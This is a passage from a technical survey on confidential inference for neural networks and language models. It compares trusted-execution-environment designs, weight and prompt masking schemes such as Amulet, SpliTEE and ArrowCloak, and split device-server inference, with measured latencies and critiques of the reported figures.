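| SecureInfer | 123 ms | 118 ms | 5.92 s |

SecureInfer was 4.7 times as fast as the enclave and took 2.06 times as long as the GPU. The paper's conclusion gives the speedup as 3.7 times, perhaps because that figure includes only the increase over the enclave's speed.

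These results are weaker evidence about decoding than they appear to be. The first token requires a pass over all 300 input tokens, while each later token should require a pass over only one, which should be far faster on a CPU. Yet the two times are almost the same. The most likely explanation is that the test reprocessed the whole text for every token instead of reusing a key-value cache. If so, the crossings carried much more data than they would in normal decoding, and the processors did far more arithmetic per crossing.

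It is also unclear which operations ran on the GPU. The paper's abstract describes sending linear operations to the GPU in encrypted form, but its list of components places the attention and feed-forward matrices in the enclave and the activation functions on the GPU. The second split would leave nearly all the arithmetic in the enclave, which is hard to reconcile with a 4.7-fold gain. The model also has only four layers. At the same speed per layer, a full 32-layer version would take nearly a second per token.

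Nayan and colleagues also measured energy. With four layers, SecureInfer used 1.8 times as much energy per token as the GPU alone. With one layer it used 4.6 times as much.

### Hiding the prompts

SpliTEE hides prompts rather than weights. Batan Arachchige and colleagues compared the possible set-ups on one server, using 45 prompts of about 100 tokens in batches of 15. The 3-billion-weight Llama took 13 times as long on the ordinary CPU as on the GPU alone, and 14 times as long in a TDX virtual machine. TDX protection therefore added less than a tenth to the ordinary CPU time, and the rest of the slowdown came from not using the GPU.

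With masks, the split model took 8.4 times as long on average as running on the GPU. Masking added only 8 to 9%. Splitting helped more with Qwen3-4B, which took nearly 83 seconds to write an 800-token answer in TDX and at most 36 seconds with the split and masks.

One pass through the Llama model includes 169 offloaded operations, six in each of 28 layers and one at the end. An 800-token answer therefore requires about 135,000 offloaded operations, but each one processes fifteen prompts at once. For a single user, the fixed times would make up a larger share of the total time.

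Part of the remaining gap to the GPU may come from a matrix multiplication that stays in the TEE. The input to the last step of the feed-forward block is wide and its values can vary a great deal, so the noise needed to hide it was large enough to cause rounding errors that changed the model's answers. Storing each value in eight bytes would fix the errors but enlarge the noise bank and the transfers. Batan Arachchige and colleagues therefore compute this step in the TEE, where it takes about 700 million multiplications per token, more than a fifth of the model's total. They say the steps left in the TEE have little effect on overall time, which is surprising for that much arithmetic on a CPU.

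Rounding errors matter more in text generation than in image classification, because one different token can change everything that follows. Under SpliTEE's standard noise setting, 84 of 100 test answers matched the unsplit model's word for word. A stronger noise setting reduced this to 10. With Slalom's integer masks, no answers matched word for word, although their meaning stayed close to the original. Generating 800 tokens also took almost 5 seconds longer with these masks.

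GELO hides prompts without storing corrections. The TEE puts the hidden vectors of several tokens into a table, *H*, and multiplies it by a secret matrix, *A*. The GPU multiplies the mixed table by the weights, *W*, and returns *AHW*. The TEE multiplies this by the inverse of *A* to get *HW*. *A* has a row and a column for each token, so mixing more tokens takes more work. For a single token, *A* is one number, which only scales the vector, so a server would presumably have to mix tokens from several users during decoding. GELO is meant for clusters with a few protected GPUs, such as Nvidia's H200, and many ordinary ones, so a fast, protected GPU can do the mixing.

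The speed-ups for LoRO, SecureInfer and SpliTEE differ widely, mainly because the whole-model comparison does:

| System | Protects | Split model, relative to no protection | Whole model in the TEE, relative to no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRO | Weights | 1.49× | 112× |
| SecureInfer | Weights | 2.06× | 9.6× |
| SpliTEE | Prompts | 8.4× | 14× |

LoRO runs about 75 times faster than full shielding, while SpliTEE runs less than twice as fast. Xiong and colleagues link the hundred-fold slowdown to paging, which a TDX machine with plenty of memory avoids.

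### Private adapters on a public model

Many companies start from a public language model, leave its weights unchanged, and train only a small addition called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The adapter places two narrow matrices alongside each chosen weight matrix. The first reduces the input to a few numbers, often 8 or 16, the second expands them again, and the model adds the result to the weight matrix's ordinary output. Only the adapters contain anything private, so it seems natural to shield them and leave everything else on the GPU.

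The adapters need little computation. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, an adapter that narrows to 16 numbers takes 131,072 multiplications per token, compared with 16.8 million for the layer itself. At the CPU speed estimated earlier from Lutsch and colleagues' smallest network, this takes 8 to 12 microseconds. But the activations must move from the GPU to the adapter and back. Two small copies and a switch take about 36 microseconds, at least three times as long as the arithmetic, and the model may have several adapters in every layer.

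In *AegisGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that shielding every adapter was too slow because of communication. Their system adds random noise to the adapters during training and uses reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to rank them by how much each would help someone copy the model. It shields the most sensitive ones and leaves the rest on the GPU. It also trims the shielded adapters, which shrinks their weights and the activations that have to cross between worlds.

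AegisGuard had a third to a half of the latency of earlier designs and used a quarter of the secure memory. Stolen copies reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when every adapter was shielded. This protection depends on how the adapters are ranked, and an adapter that looks unimportant against one attack could still help another.

A cloud service may need to protect the user's prompt as well as the adapter, because they belong to different people who may both distrust the cloud operator. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes an earlier system for this setting, LoRATEE, which keeps private adapters and non-linear steps in a TEE and sends masked activations to a GPU. The LoRATEE tests used an Nvidia A100 and SGX in simulation mode, so the results exclude the overhead of SGX's hardware protection.

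Li, Ma and Yan's service processes the user's prompt with the public model and the private adapter inside one TDX virtual machine, without a GPU, rather than splitting the model. The user and the adapter's owner each check what software the machine is running before they send it anything secret. The service runs Qwen3-0.6B, with most weights stored in four bits, on a cloud machine with eight virtual processors and 32 GB of memory.

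Requests took 1.445 seconds on average through the service and 1.432 seconds when the researchers ran the same model directly. The average difference in paired measurements was 0.94%. Both versions ran inside TDX, so this figure covers only the network connection, encryption and scheduling around the model. It does not show how much time TDX itself adds, or how much faster a GPU would have been. The service added 2.2% to the shortest requests and 0.5% to the longest, since most of the added time does not depend on length. The process needed at most 3.47 GB of memory, which a TDX machine can easily supply but a phone's secure region could not.

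The test requests produced an average of 40 tokens, so each token took about 36 milliseconds, including the time spent on the prompt. That is fast enough for a chat, and it requires no crossings inside the model and no stored masks. A model with 8 billion weights, about thirteen times as many, would take nearly half a second per token at the same speed per weight.

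## Designs that cross the boundary less often

A language model split at every linear layer can need 128 round trips per token, and even a small image classifier needs about twenty per picture. Designers can reduce that number by having the secure world run several consecutive layers in one call. They can also have the accelerator run the layers using a mask that can stay on the data through many of them, so the data doesn't have to return to the secure world after each one.

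### Running several layers in one call

Some designs run the whole network in TrustZone's secure world but load one layer at a time, because secure memory is too small to hold all the layers. *DeepTrustRT* (Babar and Hasan, 2024) loads as many consecutive layers as will fit and runs them together, a method called layer fusion. It is meant for real-time systems such as drones, where each computation has a deadline.

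They timed the calls a program makes to use OP-TEE on a Raspberry Pi:

| Call | Time |
|---|---|
| Connect to the secure world | 0.24 ms |
| Open a session | 18 ms |
| Run a command | 0.28 ms |
| Close the session | 1.18 ms |
| Disconnect | 0.11 ms |

The sequence of calls takes about 20 milliseconds. A network with sixteen layers of 1 MB each would spend 320 milliseconds on these calls if it opened a new session for every layer. With 8 MB of secure memory, the layers could be fused into two sessions, which would take 40 milliseconds of calls.

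Most of that saving disappears if the program keeps one session open for all its commands. Sixteen separate commands would then take about 24 milliseconds, less than the two fused sessions. Fusing commands within the open session would save only about 4 milliseconds per run.

Fusion also needs more secure memory, because all the layers in a group must fit at once. One of Babar and Hasan's example networks has eight layers that total 11.4 MB. Loading them one at a time requires 5.84 MB for weights, the size of the largest layer. Grouping the first six layers together and the last two together cuts the calls from eight to two but raises the peak to 7.2 MB. A layer that is too large on its own must be compressed first. Babar and Hasan use a published compression method that reduced VGG16 from 552 to 11.3 MB in storage with little loss of accuracy, but the secure world needs more space than that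 to unpack the weights before using them.

If a group of layers leaves memory free, layers from another network can fill it. In one example, three networks with five layers each need fifteen calls when each layer runs alone, five when each group holds layers from only one network, and four when groups can mix networks. *Real-Time Scheduling of TrustZone-enabled DNN Workloads* (Babar and Hasan, 2022) describes an earlier version of this method, which let up to 21% more task sets meet their deadlines on a heavily loaded processor.

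Another example from *DeepTrustRT* shows the effect on deadlines. Three networks need 290, 270 and 290 units of computing time and must run every 700, 1,500 and 3,000 units, respectively. The computation alone would keep the processor busy 69% of the time. Adding 20 units of overhead per layer raises the load to 105%, so some runs must finish late. Fusion lowers the load to 79%.

In simulations with three small image networks, fusion reduced the number of switches by a factor of 5 to 11, and up to three times as many sets of tasks met all their deadlines. The threefold gain is hard to interpret because the layer-by-layer method met many deadlines under light load. At 20 milliseconds per layer, it should have missed them all, since the listed settings give each network at least five layers and a deadline of 50 to 100 milliseconds.

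Babar and Hasan added two object-detection networks to the 18 tasks of the ArduPilot drone autopilot on a Raspberry Pi. Two tasks missed their deadlines when the layers ran separately, and none did when the layers were fused.

Fusion's effect on measured delays was less consistent. Protection added 1.34 seconds to AlexNet's response time with fusion and 2.39 seconds without it. But it added more time with fusion than without it for Tiny Darknet (2.95 seconds against 1.54) and YOLOv3-tiny (6.96 against 5.62). The paper also gives these delays as percentages, which are lower with fusion for all three networks.

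Fusion can also delay urgent work. Babar and Hasan assume that nothing can interrupt a task in the secure world, so a more urgent task has to wait for a whole group of layers to finish instead of just one layer.

### Masks that cancel between layers

Fusion does nothing for a design that sends its linear layers to an accelerator, because the additive masks described earlier need a correction after every layer. Multiplying by secret matrices avoids this. Suppose a network has two linear layers with weights *W₁* and *W₂*. The secure world chooses three secret matrices, *Q₀*, *Q₁* and *Q₂*, and stores disguised weights in ordinary memory:

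**W₁′ = Q₀⁻¹ W₁ Q₁  and  W₂′ = Q₁⁻¹ W₂ Q₂**

For an input *X*, it sends the accelerator *XQ₀*. The accelerator multiplies by the two disguised matrices in turn, and the neighbouring secrets cancel:

**(X Q₀)(Q₀⁻¹ W₁ Q₁)(Q₁⁻¹ W₂ Q₂) = X W₁ W₂ Q₂**

Only *Q₂* is left, and the secure world removes it at the end. The same method works with single numbers. With an input of 3 and weights of 4 and 5, the correct answer is 60. If the secrets are 2, 10 and 7, the accelerator receives an input of 6 and weights of 20 and 3.5. It returns 420, which the secure world divides by 7 to get 60.

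As with additive masks, the non-linear steps between the linear layers are the obstacle. Suppose a layer produces 3 and −1, and the mask replaces them with their sum and difference, 2 and 4. A ReLU leaves both unchanged because neither is negative. Removing the mask then gives 3 and −1, but a ReLU applied to the original values would give 3 and 0.

*ObfuscaTune* (2024) keeps non-linear steps such as layer normalisation in the TEE, where they need little memory because they have few weights. Running these steps unmasked outside the TEE would avoid the trip back to it, but *Amulet* explains that anyone who could see the values around a non-linear step could work out the weights of the layer before it.

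### Amulet

Amulet, a design published in December 2025, keeps the data masked through the non-linear steps as well. The whole network runs outside the enclave:

1. When the model first arrives, the enclave decrypts it, disguises the weights and stores them in ordinary memory.
2. For each request, the input enters the enclave, which masks it with fresh random values and sends it out.
3. The GPU runs every layer on the masked data.
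4. The result enters the enclave, which removes the mask and releases only the final label.

Each inference therefore needs two interactions with the enclave, however many layers the network has.

Amulet handles ReLU by reordering the hidden values and multiplying them by positive numbers, since both changes can be undone after the ReLU without affecting the result. The GPU first multiplies the masked data by matrices that the enclave prepared. This turns each hidden value into a block of several copies, each multiplied by a different secret positive number, and shuffles all the copies. The GPU then applies the ReLU, and more prepared matrices restore the original kind of mask. For example, with secret numbers 0.5 and 0.2, a hidden value of −2 becomes −1 and −0.4, and the ReLU turns both into 0. A hidden value of 3 becomes 1.5 and 0.6, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and undoing the multiplication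 gives 3.

GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function that gives the wrong answer if its input has been scaled. Amulet therefore leaves one copy in each block unscaled and uses secret matrices to extract it afterwards. Softmax is easier to handle. The attention step needs no extra operations because shuffling the tokens only rearranges the rows and columns of the attention table.

The tests ran on a laptop with an Intel Core i7-10870H, which supports first-generation SGX, and an Nvidia RTX 2070s GPU. Inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on the GPU without protection. For image classifiers, it was 8 to 9 times as fast as running the whole network in the enclave. Together, the two ranges imply that the enclave takes roughly 22 to 43 times as long as the GPU, which agrees with the earlier measurements. All four sizes of GPT-2 took about 2.9 times as long as without protection.

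Amulet was 1.5 to 3 times as fast as TEESlice and TSQP, which return to the enclave throughout the network. It was faster mainly because it copies far less data and leaves almost no computation to the enclave. Switching less often saves little time by itself, since twenty SGX round trips take only 0.04 milliseconds.

The masks introduce small rounding errors that build up with depth, reaching 0.017 in the largest GPT-2. An extra normalisation step at the end reduced them to less than one in a million. None of the tested networks lost classification accuracy.

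### What Amulet moves elsewhere

Linear layers need no extra operations once the enclave has disguised their weights, so the remaining slowdown comes mostly from activation functions. Each ReLU or GELU requires four extra matrix multiplications on the GPU, as well as the expansion into blocks. In tests of the activation functions alone, this method was 1.5 to 3 times as fast as sending the data into the enclave, but the advantage shrank as the inputs grew.

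The speed advantage of multiplying by a secret matrix over sending the data into the enclave shrinks as the input grows. Copying a table with *n* rows and *n* columns means copying *n*² numbers, while multiplying it by a secret matrix of the same size takes *n*³ multiplications. Doubling *n* therefore makes the copying four times as much work and the multiplication eight times as much. For a large enough input, sending the data into the enclave would be faster.

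Amulet also needs more storage, because a normal ReLU has no weights but the masked version comes with five matrices. Masking increased ResNet-18 from 43 to 56 MB and ResNet-152 from 223 to 677 MB. The matrices take up ordinary memory, which is less scarce than secure memory, but tripling a model's size could still be a problem on a phone.

The enclave has to prepare new masks for every request as well. It disguises the linear weights only once, so later requests take much less preparation than the first:

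| Network | Before the first request | Before each later request |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.471 s | 0.005 s |
| VGG16 | 0.096 s | 0.008 s |
| ResNet-18 | 0.069 s | 0.006 s |
| BERT-base | 4.248 s | 0.709 s |
| GPT-2 small | 4.475 s | 0.723 s |

The latency figures leave out this preparation time because the enclave can do the work while the device is idle. For the three image networks, the enclave could keep up with 30 pictures per second even without idle time. Preparation takes longer for the two language models, and GPT-2 small would need over 70 seconds for a hundred requests.

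Masks prepared in advance also take up storage. The masked ResNet-152 is 454 MB larger than the original, mostly because of its non-linear layers. If Amulet replaces all of that material for each request, preparing for a hundred requests would take about 45 GB. Reusing masks would save time and space, but Saini and colleagues found that reusing precomputed masks weakens the protection in other designs.

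How fast Amulet generates text is still unknown. The GPT-2 tests involved classifying sentences as positive or negative, which takes one pass through the model per sentence. Generating text takes one pass per token. If each pass required 0.72 seconds of preparation, a 200-token answer would need about 145 seconds of preparation. The output is also much larger, because GPT-2 scores 50,257 possible tokens at each step. A full secret matrix for that many scores would have 2.5 billion entries, so the last layer would need a mask that takes less memory and computation.

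### SLIM and cheaper mixing

*SLIM* (ICML 2026), designed for language models, also lets masked data pass through consecutive layers. Wang and colleagues report that it runs up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier schemes that disguise the weights.

SLIM uses secret matrices that take little computation to apply. Multiplying a list of 4,096 numbers by a full secret matrix takes 16.8 million multiplications. SLIM instead divides the list into blocks and mixes each block with a Householder matrix, which performs a reflection. This takes about two multiplications per number, or roughly 8,000 for the whole list, and applying the same reflection again undoes it. SLIM combines these reflections with random reorderings so that the mixing spreads beyond a single block.

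The 13.8-fold gain is the best result, and it depends heavily on how slow the older scheme was. In the earlier worked example, crossings added 5.5 milliseconds to a token that took the GPU 16 milliseconds, so removing every crossing would make that system only about 1.3 times as fast. A 13.8-fold gain requires the older scheme to spend at least 93% of its time on work that SLIM avoids.

### ArrowCloak's cost

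In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues broke five schemes that disguise model weights with little computation, and proposed a stronger one, ArrowCloak. It multiplies each column of weights by a secret number, adds a multiple of a secret vector shared by all the columns, and then shuffles the columns. Inference still has to return to the TEE after every linear layer to undo the disguise, which takes about 12,000 multiplications per token for a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs.

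On an SGX machine, shielding the whole model added 2.83 times as much overhead as ArrowCloak. ArrowCloak's stronger disguise also made it slower than its predecessor, TSQP, which only multiplies the columns by secret numbers. *Amulet* reports that ArrowCloak's latency is roughly 1.5 times that of TSQP.

Zhou and colleagues measured where the time goes in one block of BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights:

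| Activity | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the disguise | 67 ms | 7% |
| Computing on the GPU | 6 ms | 0.7% |
| Moving data between TEE and GPU | 390 ms | 42% |
| Recovering the results in the TEE | 461 ms | 50% |

Removing most of the crossings from this system could plausibly make it more than ten times as fast, but better software would also save much of the time without changing the number of crossings. The test software was slow because it ran Python in the TEE and sent data through sockets, a general-purpose channel between programs. With a 768-token input and four bytes per number, the feed-forward part of the block moves about 24 MB. This would take 2.4 milliseconds at 10 GB per second, but the test system took 139 milliseconds.

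### How the lightweight disguises failed

ArrowCloak's protection lasted about a year. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) recovered working models using only the disguised weights and public information, without querying the protected model. The recovered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94 to 99.5% of test inputs.

Liu and colleagues also tried strengthening ArrowCloak by using many shared secret lists instead of one. A recovered copy of BERT-base agreed with the original on 95.5% of inputs with 64 lists and on 48% with 512. The copy was much less useful with 512 lists, but some of the underlying weakness remained.

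The extra lists would also cancel the benefit of offloading. Many of BERT-base's layers have 768 inputs and 768 outputs, and computing one such layer takes about 590,000 multiplications per token. Undoing a mask made from 512 lists takes about 786,000 per token, so the TEE could compute the layer itself with less work.

The September attack by Zhou and colleagues, mentioned earlier in connection with LoRO, works on the whole family of lightweight disguises. They tested it on five published schemes and then on a combination of every disguise in the family. Stolen copies averaged about 90% accuracy in each case. An attacker with the undisguised weights would have reached 91%, and one with only a public model and a little training data would have reached 62.5%.

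They also found that changing the disguise more often can make the model less safe, because each new version of the same weights gives an attacker more to compare. Frequent updates could therefore add transfer time and weaken protection.

The stronger scheme that Zhou and colleagues propose ran the BERT block in 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. It reduced the accuracy of stolen copies to 62% on average, but the attack used to make those copies was not designed to defeat it.

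### Do fewer crossings expose more of the model?

Amulet and SLIM may expose more of the model to an attacker. A TEE that handles every non-linear step can replace the mask between layers. In Amulet and SLIM, the data does not return to the TEE between layers, so all the protection depends on masks that stay in ordinary memory, and neighbouring layers share the same secrets. The matrices that carry data through the non-linear steps are also exposed. A flaw in the method could therefore affect the entire network.

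Layer fusion avoids this problem because every layer still runs in the secure world. The objection is partly valid for designs that offload layers, but the number of crossings is a poor measure of exposure. ArrowCloak returns to the TEE after every linear layer, yet it leaves the disguised weights of all those layers in ordinary memory, and Liu and colleagues recovered them.

Crossing less often can also make stronger masks practical. A TEE that must remove the mask after each layer is limited to the lightweight masks that later failed. Amulet's enclave removes the mask only at the end, so its linear layers can use full secret matrices that mix all the columns together.

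Amulet is outside the family that Zhou and colleagues broke, and they did not test it. It comes with a proof that each layer's disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. That guarantee is probably too strong, because the masks are ordinary decimal numbers, which cannot hide values completely. Multiplying by invertible matrices also preserves some properties of a weight matrix, such as its rank (the number of independent columns). Neither point amounts to an attack, but a company relying on Amulet would be trusting a newer and less tested disguise than the ones that failed in 2026.

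## Keeping part of the model on a server

The disguises that failed in 2026 all left the private weights on the device in some form. A company can avoid this by keeping the private layers on its own server and shipping only the rest. The device then needs no TEE, and its owner cannot copy the private weights because they are never on it. But the two parts of the model must now communicate over a network. An SGX round trip takes a few microseconds, while a round trip to a server over the internet often takes 50 milliseconds or more, over ten thousand times as long.

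For one visit to the server,

**time = device time + upload size ÷ upload bandwidth + round-trip time + server time + download size ÷ download bandwidth**

The round-trip time is how long an almost empty message takes to reach the server and come back. It depends on distance and routing, so more bandwidth does not shorten it. If the network is split at several points, each visit to the server adds another round trip.

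### How many cuts a network link can bear

Slalom moves over 50 MB per image between its enclave and GPU. Sending 50 MB (400 Mbit) over a 100 Mbit/s network would take 4 seconds, compared with 5 milliseconds at the 10 GB/s assumed earlier for a GPU in the same machine. A model split across a network therefore has to be divided where the activations are small.

When a language model writes an answer, the number of round trips matters more than the amount of data. With one 50-millisecond round trip per token, the model can write at most 20 tokens per second, even if both sides compute instantly. With one round trip for each of 32 layers, a token takes 1.6 seconds and a 200-token answer takes more than five minutes. The earlier example with 128 round trips would need 6.4 seconds per token.

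Over the internet, a chat model can therefore make only about one visit to the server per token without becoming too slow. A second visit would lower the limit to 10 tokens per second, before counting computation time. An image classifier with 200 milliseconds to answer could make two or three visits if each carried little data. On a local network with a 1-millisecond round trip, 32 visits would add only 32 milliseconds.

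### Neurosurgeon

The usual method of choosing a cut from layer times and activation sizes goes back to Kang, Hauswald and colleagues (2017), in *Neurosurgeon*. They wanted faster answers and longer battery life rather than secrecy. Their test device was an Nvidia Jetson TK1, a board with a tablet-class processor, and their server had an Nvidia K40 GPU. For AlexNet and a 152 KB photograph, they measured:

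| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Upload the photograph over 3G | 870 ms |
| Upload it over LTE | 180 ms |
| Upload it over Wi-Fi | 95 ms |
| Run AlexNet on the device's CPU | 382 ms |
| Run AlexNet on the device's GPU | 81 ms |
| Run AlexNet on the server's GPU | 6 ms |

Sending the photograph to the server over Wi-Fi and running AlexNet there took about 101 milliseconds in total, longer than running the whole network on the device's GPU. Splitting the network just before its first fully connected layer was faster than either. It halved the time compared with using the server alone, which implies about 50 milliseconds. AlexNet's early layers run quickly and shrink the data, while the first fully connected layer takes 45% of the device's computing time.

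Neurosurgeon finds such cuts automatically. It first times many layers of each type on the device and the server, and fits formulas that predict a layer's time from its dimensions. When an app runs a network, Neurosurgeon estimates the total time for a cut after each layer by adding the predicted device time up to the cut, the predicted server time after it, and the activation size divided by the current bandwidth. It then picks the cut with the lowest total. The total leaves out the round-trip time. This omission matters little when processing a photograph takes one trip to the server, but it would be serious for a language model.

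Kang and colleagues tested Neurosurgeon on eight networks over three kinds of wireless connection, with the device using either its CPU or its GPU. It found the best cut in 44 of the 48 settings and was on average 3.1 times as fast as using the server alone. Most of that gain came from running the whole network on the device. When choosing a cut to save time, Neurosurgeon split a network between the device and the server in only one setting, which was AlexNet on Wi-Fi with the device's GPU.

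Neurosurgeon does not hide any weights, because the device and the server both hold the complete model. A company that keeps some layers only on the server loses the option of running everything on the device, which was often the fastest choice. AlexNet's best split would suit such a company, because the server would run the fully connected layers, which contain most of the weights.

### Language models over real networks

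Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, measured a split over the public internet. The model was Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. The first two and last two ran on a local Nvidia RTX 3090, and the other 28 ran on a rented A100. The aim was to keep the user's text off the server, not to hide weights, but the delays would be the same if the middle layers were private. Each token took about 120 milliseconds:

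| Activity | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network round trip | 77.4 ms | 64% |
| Four layers and the output step on the local GPU | 26.2 ms | 22% |
| 28 layers on the server | 15.9 ms | 13% |
| Packing and unpacking data | 1.0 ms | 1% |

The split model ran at 8.3 tokens per second, while the RTX 3090 alone could run the whole model at about 39. Cunningham calculates that the split would reach 15.9 tokens per second with a 20-millisecond round trip and 5.2 with a 150-millisecond one. A 12-billion-weight model was nearly as fast as the smaller one, at 8.0 tokens per second, because the network delay stayed the same and the server took only 5 milliseconds longer. The relative slowdown from splitting should therefore shrink as models grow.

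A cloud service that runs the whole model avoids most of this delay because it can stream its answer without waiting for the user's device. The user waits for the network about once per answer instead of once per token. For a 200-token answer, network round trips take over 15 seconds in Cunningham's split.

With long prompts, bandwidth becomes the larger problem. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Hat-Shaped Device-Cloud Collaborative Inference Framework for Large Language Models*, ran the first two layers and the output step of a 7-billion-weight model on Jetson devices and the rest on a server, connected by Wi-Fi. With a prompt of about 2,000 tokens, the first output token took 3.57 seconds, including 3.20 seconds of communication. The formula gives a similar communication time of 2.7 seconds, based on about 16 MB of activations in each direction and the best Wi-Fi speeds in their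 main tests, 10 MB per second up and 15 down.

### First, middle or last layers

One continuous group of private layers needs one round trip per token wherever it sits in the model. Its position determines which way the large transfers go and what the server learns about the user. The table uses the earlier example of a 512-token prompt with 4.2 MB of activations at a cut:

| Private layers on the server | Upload for the prompt | Download for the prompt | What reaches the server |
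|---|---|---|---|
| First | A few kilobytes of text | 4.2 MB | The prompt and each new token |
| Middle | 4.2 MB | 4.2 MB | Activations only |
| Last | 4.2 MB | One token | Activations and the answer |

At 100 Mbit/s, each 4.2 MB transfer takes about a third of a second. The download is large when the device runs later layers, because those layers need the activations of every prompt token to build their part of the key-value cache.

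Each side has to keep the key-value cache for its own layers, because sending cache entries to the other side would multiply the traffic. In a model shaped like the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 28 layers add about 115 KB to the cache for every token, while the token's activations at the cut take up only 8 KB.

Split models often put the private layers last. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes a proprietary model whose first blocks run on the user's device, while the server keeps the remaining blocks and the final step that scores possible tokens. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) leaves only the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, on the user's machine, inside an SGX enclave. This split protects nearly all the weights but saves the server almost no work. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) also puts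 the private layers last, after public layers that run on the user's device. It runs the private layers under a cryptographic protocol that hides the user's activations from the server, which adds far more computation than an ordinary split.

Without such a protocol, sending activations to the server gives the user limited privacy. In Cunningham's tests, a simple attack recovered about 59% of the tokens when the device ran two layers before the cut, and 35% when it ran eight.

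A company could also keep both the first and the last layers on the server. This still takes only one round trip per token, because the server can feed each token it produces into the first layers before contacting the device again. But the prompt requires large transfers in both directions.

### Withholding part of each matrix

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) splits a model specifically to protect its weights. The server keeps the most important part of selected weight matrices, rather than whole layers. SLIP uses singular value decomposition, a standard method that writes a matrix as a sum of simple matrices, ordered from the largest contribution to the smallest. The first few stay on the server, and the device gets the rest.

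In tests on three language models, removing fewer than ten of these tables from a single matrix in some layers ruined the predictions. Skipping whole blocks did the most damage near the start of the model and the second most near the end. Refael and colleagues tried to repair the exposed part of one model by retraining it on public data. The repair failed when the device held up to 97.5% of the weights in the tested splits, but became easier as the server withheld less.

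For each selected matrix, the device and the server use the additive masking described earlier, with the server in place of the secure world. The server also adds the contribution of its own part of the matrix before applying the non-linear step. In *SLIP-SEC*, Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) prove that these exchanges reveal nothing to the device beyond its own weights, the input and the answer. The proof assumes that the device's part is useless to a thief on its own, an assumption that only experiments can support.

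Refael and colleagues estimated a total delay of 222 milliseconds for a simplified version of Llama 2 with a 32-token input, including 150 milliseconds on the device and 71 for the network. The server kept 50 tables from each of 70 matrices, out of 224 in total, and did 1.5% of the operations.

The paper's estimate of network time is far too low. Its formula gives 18.5 million numbers to transfer, but its results list only 1.848 million, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. At four bytes per number and the assumed 25 MB per second, the transfers would take 3 seconds. The estimate also includes the 35-millisecond network delay only once, although each of the 70 matrices needs its own exchange. Seventy delays add 2.45 seconds, which brings the total to about 5.6 seconds.

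For each later token, the data would shrink to 2.3 MB, which would take less than 0.1 seconds to send, but the 70 delays would remain. Matrices that take the same input could share an exchange, which would reduce the number of exchanges to about 40 and the total delay to 1.4 seconds per token. That is still too slow for a chat over the internet. Refael and colleagues suggest using stronger versions of SLIP for work such as indexing documents, where nobody is waiting. SLIP would be better suited to a fast local link, such as one between a TEE and a GPU in the same machine.

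### Sending fewer bytes

Compressing activations helps when bandwidth is the limit. At 100 Mbit/s, one token's 8 KB takes 0.7 milliseconds to send, so even perfect compression would save almost nothing compared with a 50-millisecond round trip. At 1 Mbit/s, the same 8 KB takes 66 milliseconds, and compressing it to a quarter saves about 50 milliseconds.

Rounding activations to four bits can ruin the model's output, because a few extreme values force a coarse scale on all the others. *RAC* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sending only the difference between the activations and a reference that both sides already have. For a prompt, the reference can be the activations of a passage that appeared in an earlier request. For a reply, it can be the activations the device has just uploaded. For each generated token, a small network on each side predicts the next activations from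 the previous ones, and the prediction serves as the reference. The differences are smaller and more even than the original values, so rounding distorts them less.

RAC compression reduced the activation data to about 28% of its original size for prompts and 25% for generated tokens. One 9-billion-weight model solved 81% of a set of school mathematics problems without compression, 80% with RAC and 2% with plain four-bit rounding. Over emulated network links, the first token arrived 1.24 to 2.72 times as fast on average, and later tokens 1.01 to 2.79 times as fast. The gains for later tokens were generally largest on the slowest links. In a separate test of 25 bandwidth combinations, later tokens arrived at least as fast without compression in seven, mostly on fast links, where compression took more time than it saved.

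The best place to split the model may also depend on how well the activations compress. *FourierCompress* (2025) reports that they compress best after the first layer, where its method made them 7.6 times smaller with an average accuracy loss of less than 0.3%. Splitting there leaves nearly the whole model on the server.

The device can also send a long prompt in pieces, so that the server processes one piece while the next is on its way. Xie and colleagues choose the size of the pieces based on the current bandwidth and server load. Very small pieces add delay. Splitting a 2,000-token prompt into 32-token pieces made the first output token take about 6.6 times as long.

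### Several tokens per round trip

Most of the time taken to generate a token is spent waiting for the network, so the most direct remedy is to get more than one token from each round trip. In the method that *DSSD* (2025) builds on, a small language model on the device drafts several tokens, and a large model on the server checks them all in one pass. The server accepts the tokens before the first wrong one and sends back a replacement for it. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds and yields an average of three tokens, the system can generate up to 60 tokens per second instead of 20.

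Cunningham used a variant that guesses upcoming tokens from short sequences that appeared in earlier passes, so it needs no second model. Each round trip yielded an average of 1.21 tokens, and speed rose from 8.3 to 9.3 tokens per second. Checking guesses takes extra time, so the method needs about 1.15 to 1.20 tokens per round trip to break even. In a separate setting, code generation sped up by 27% because code is repetitive, while creative writing slowed slightly.

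Xie and colleagues' system combines drafting with split prompts. At four new requests per second, it cut the time between tokens by 41% compared with a plain split, and by 75% for a larger model with longer prompts.

Their drafting model contains a small network trained to imitate the server's layers. This is harmless if the aim is to protect the user's text, but a company that wants to hide those layers would be shipping an approximation of them. The predictors in RAC raise a similar concern, since they learn from activations at the cut. A drafting model trained only on public data would avoid the problem, though the server would probably reject more of its guesses.

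### Delays, server load and outages

Network delay varies, and a model's owner cannot fully control it. Cunningham rented GPUs in Texas from two providers. One allowed direct connections, with round trips of 80 to 100 milliseconds. The other sent all traffic through Virginia, which raised round trips to between 200 and 400 milliseconds and cut the speed to 1.2 tokens per second. Xie and colleagues saw Wi-Fi upload speeds vary between 5 and 10 MB per second, depending on distance, interference and competition from other devices.

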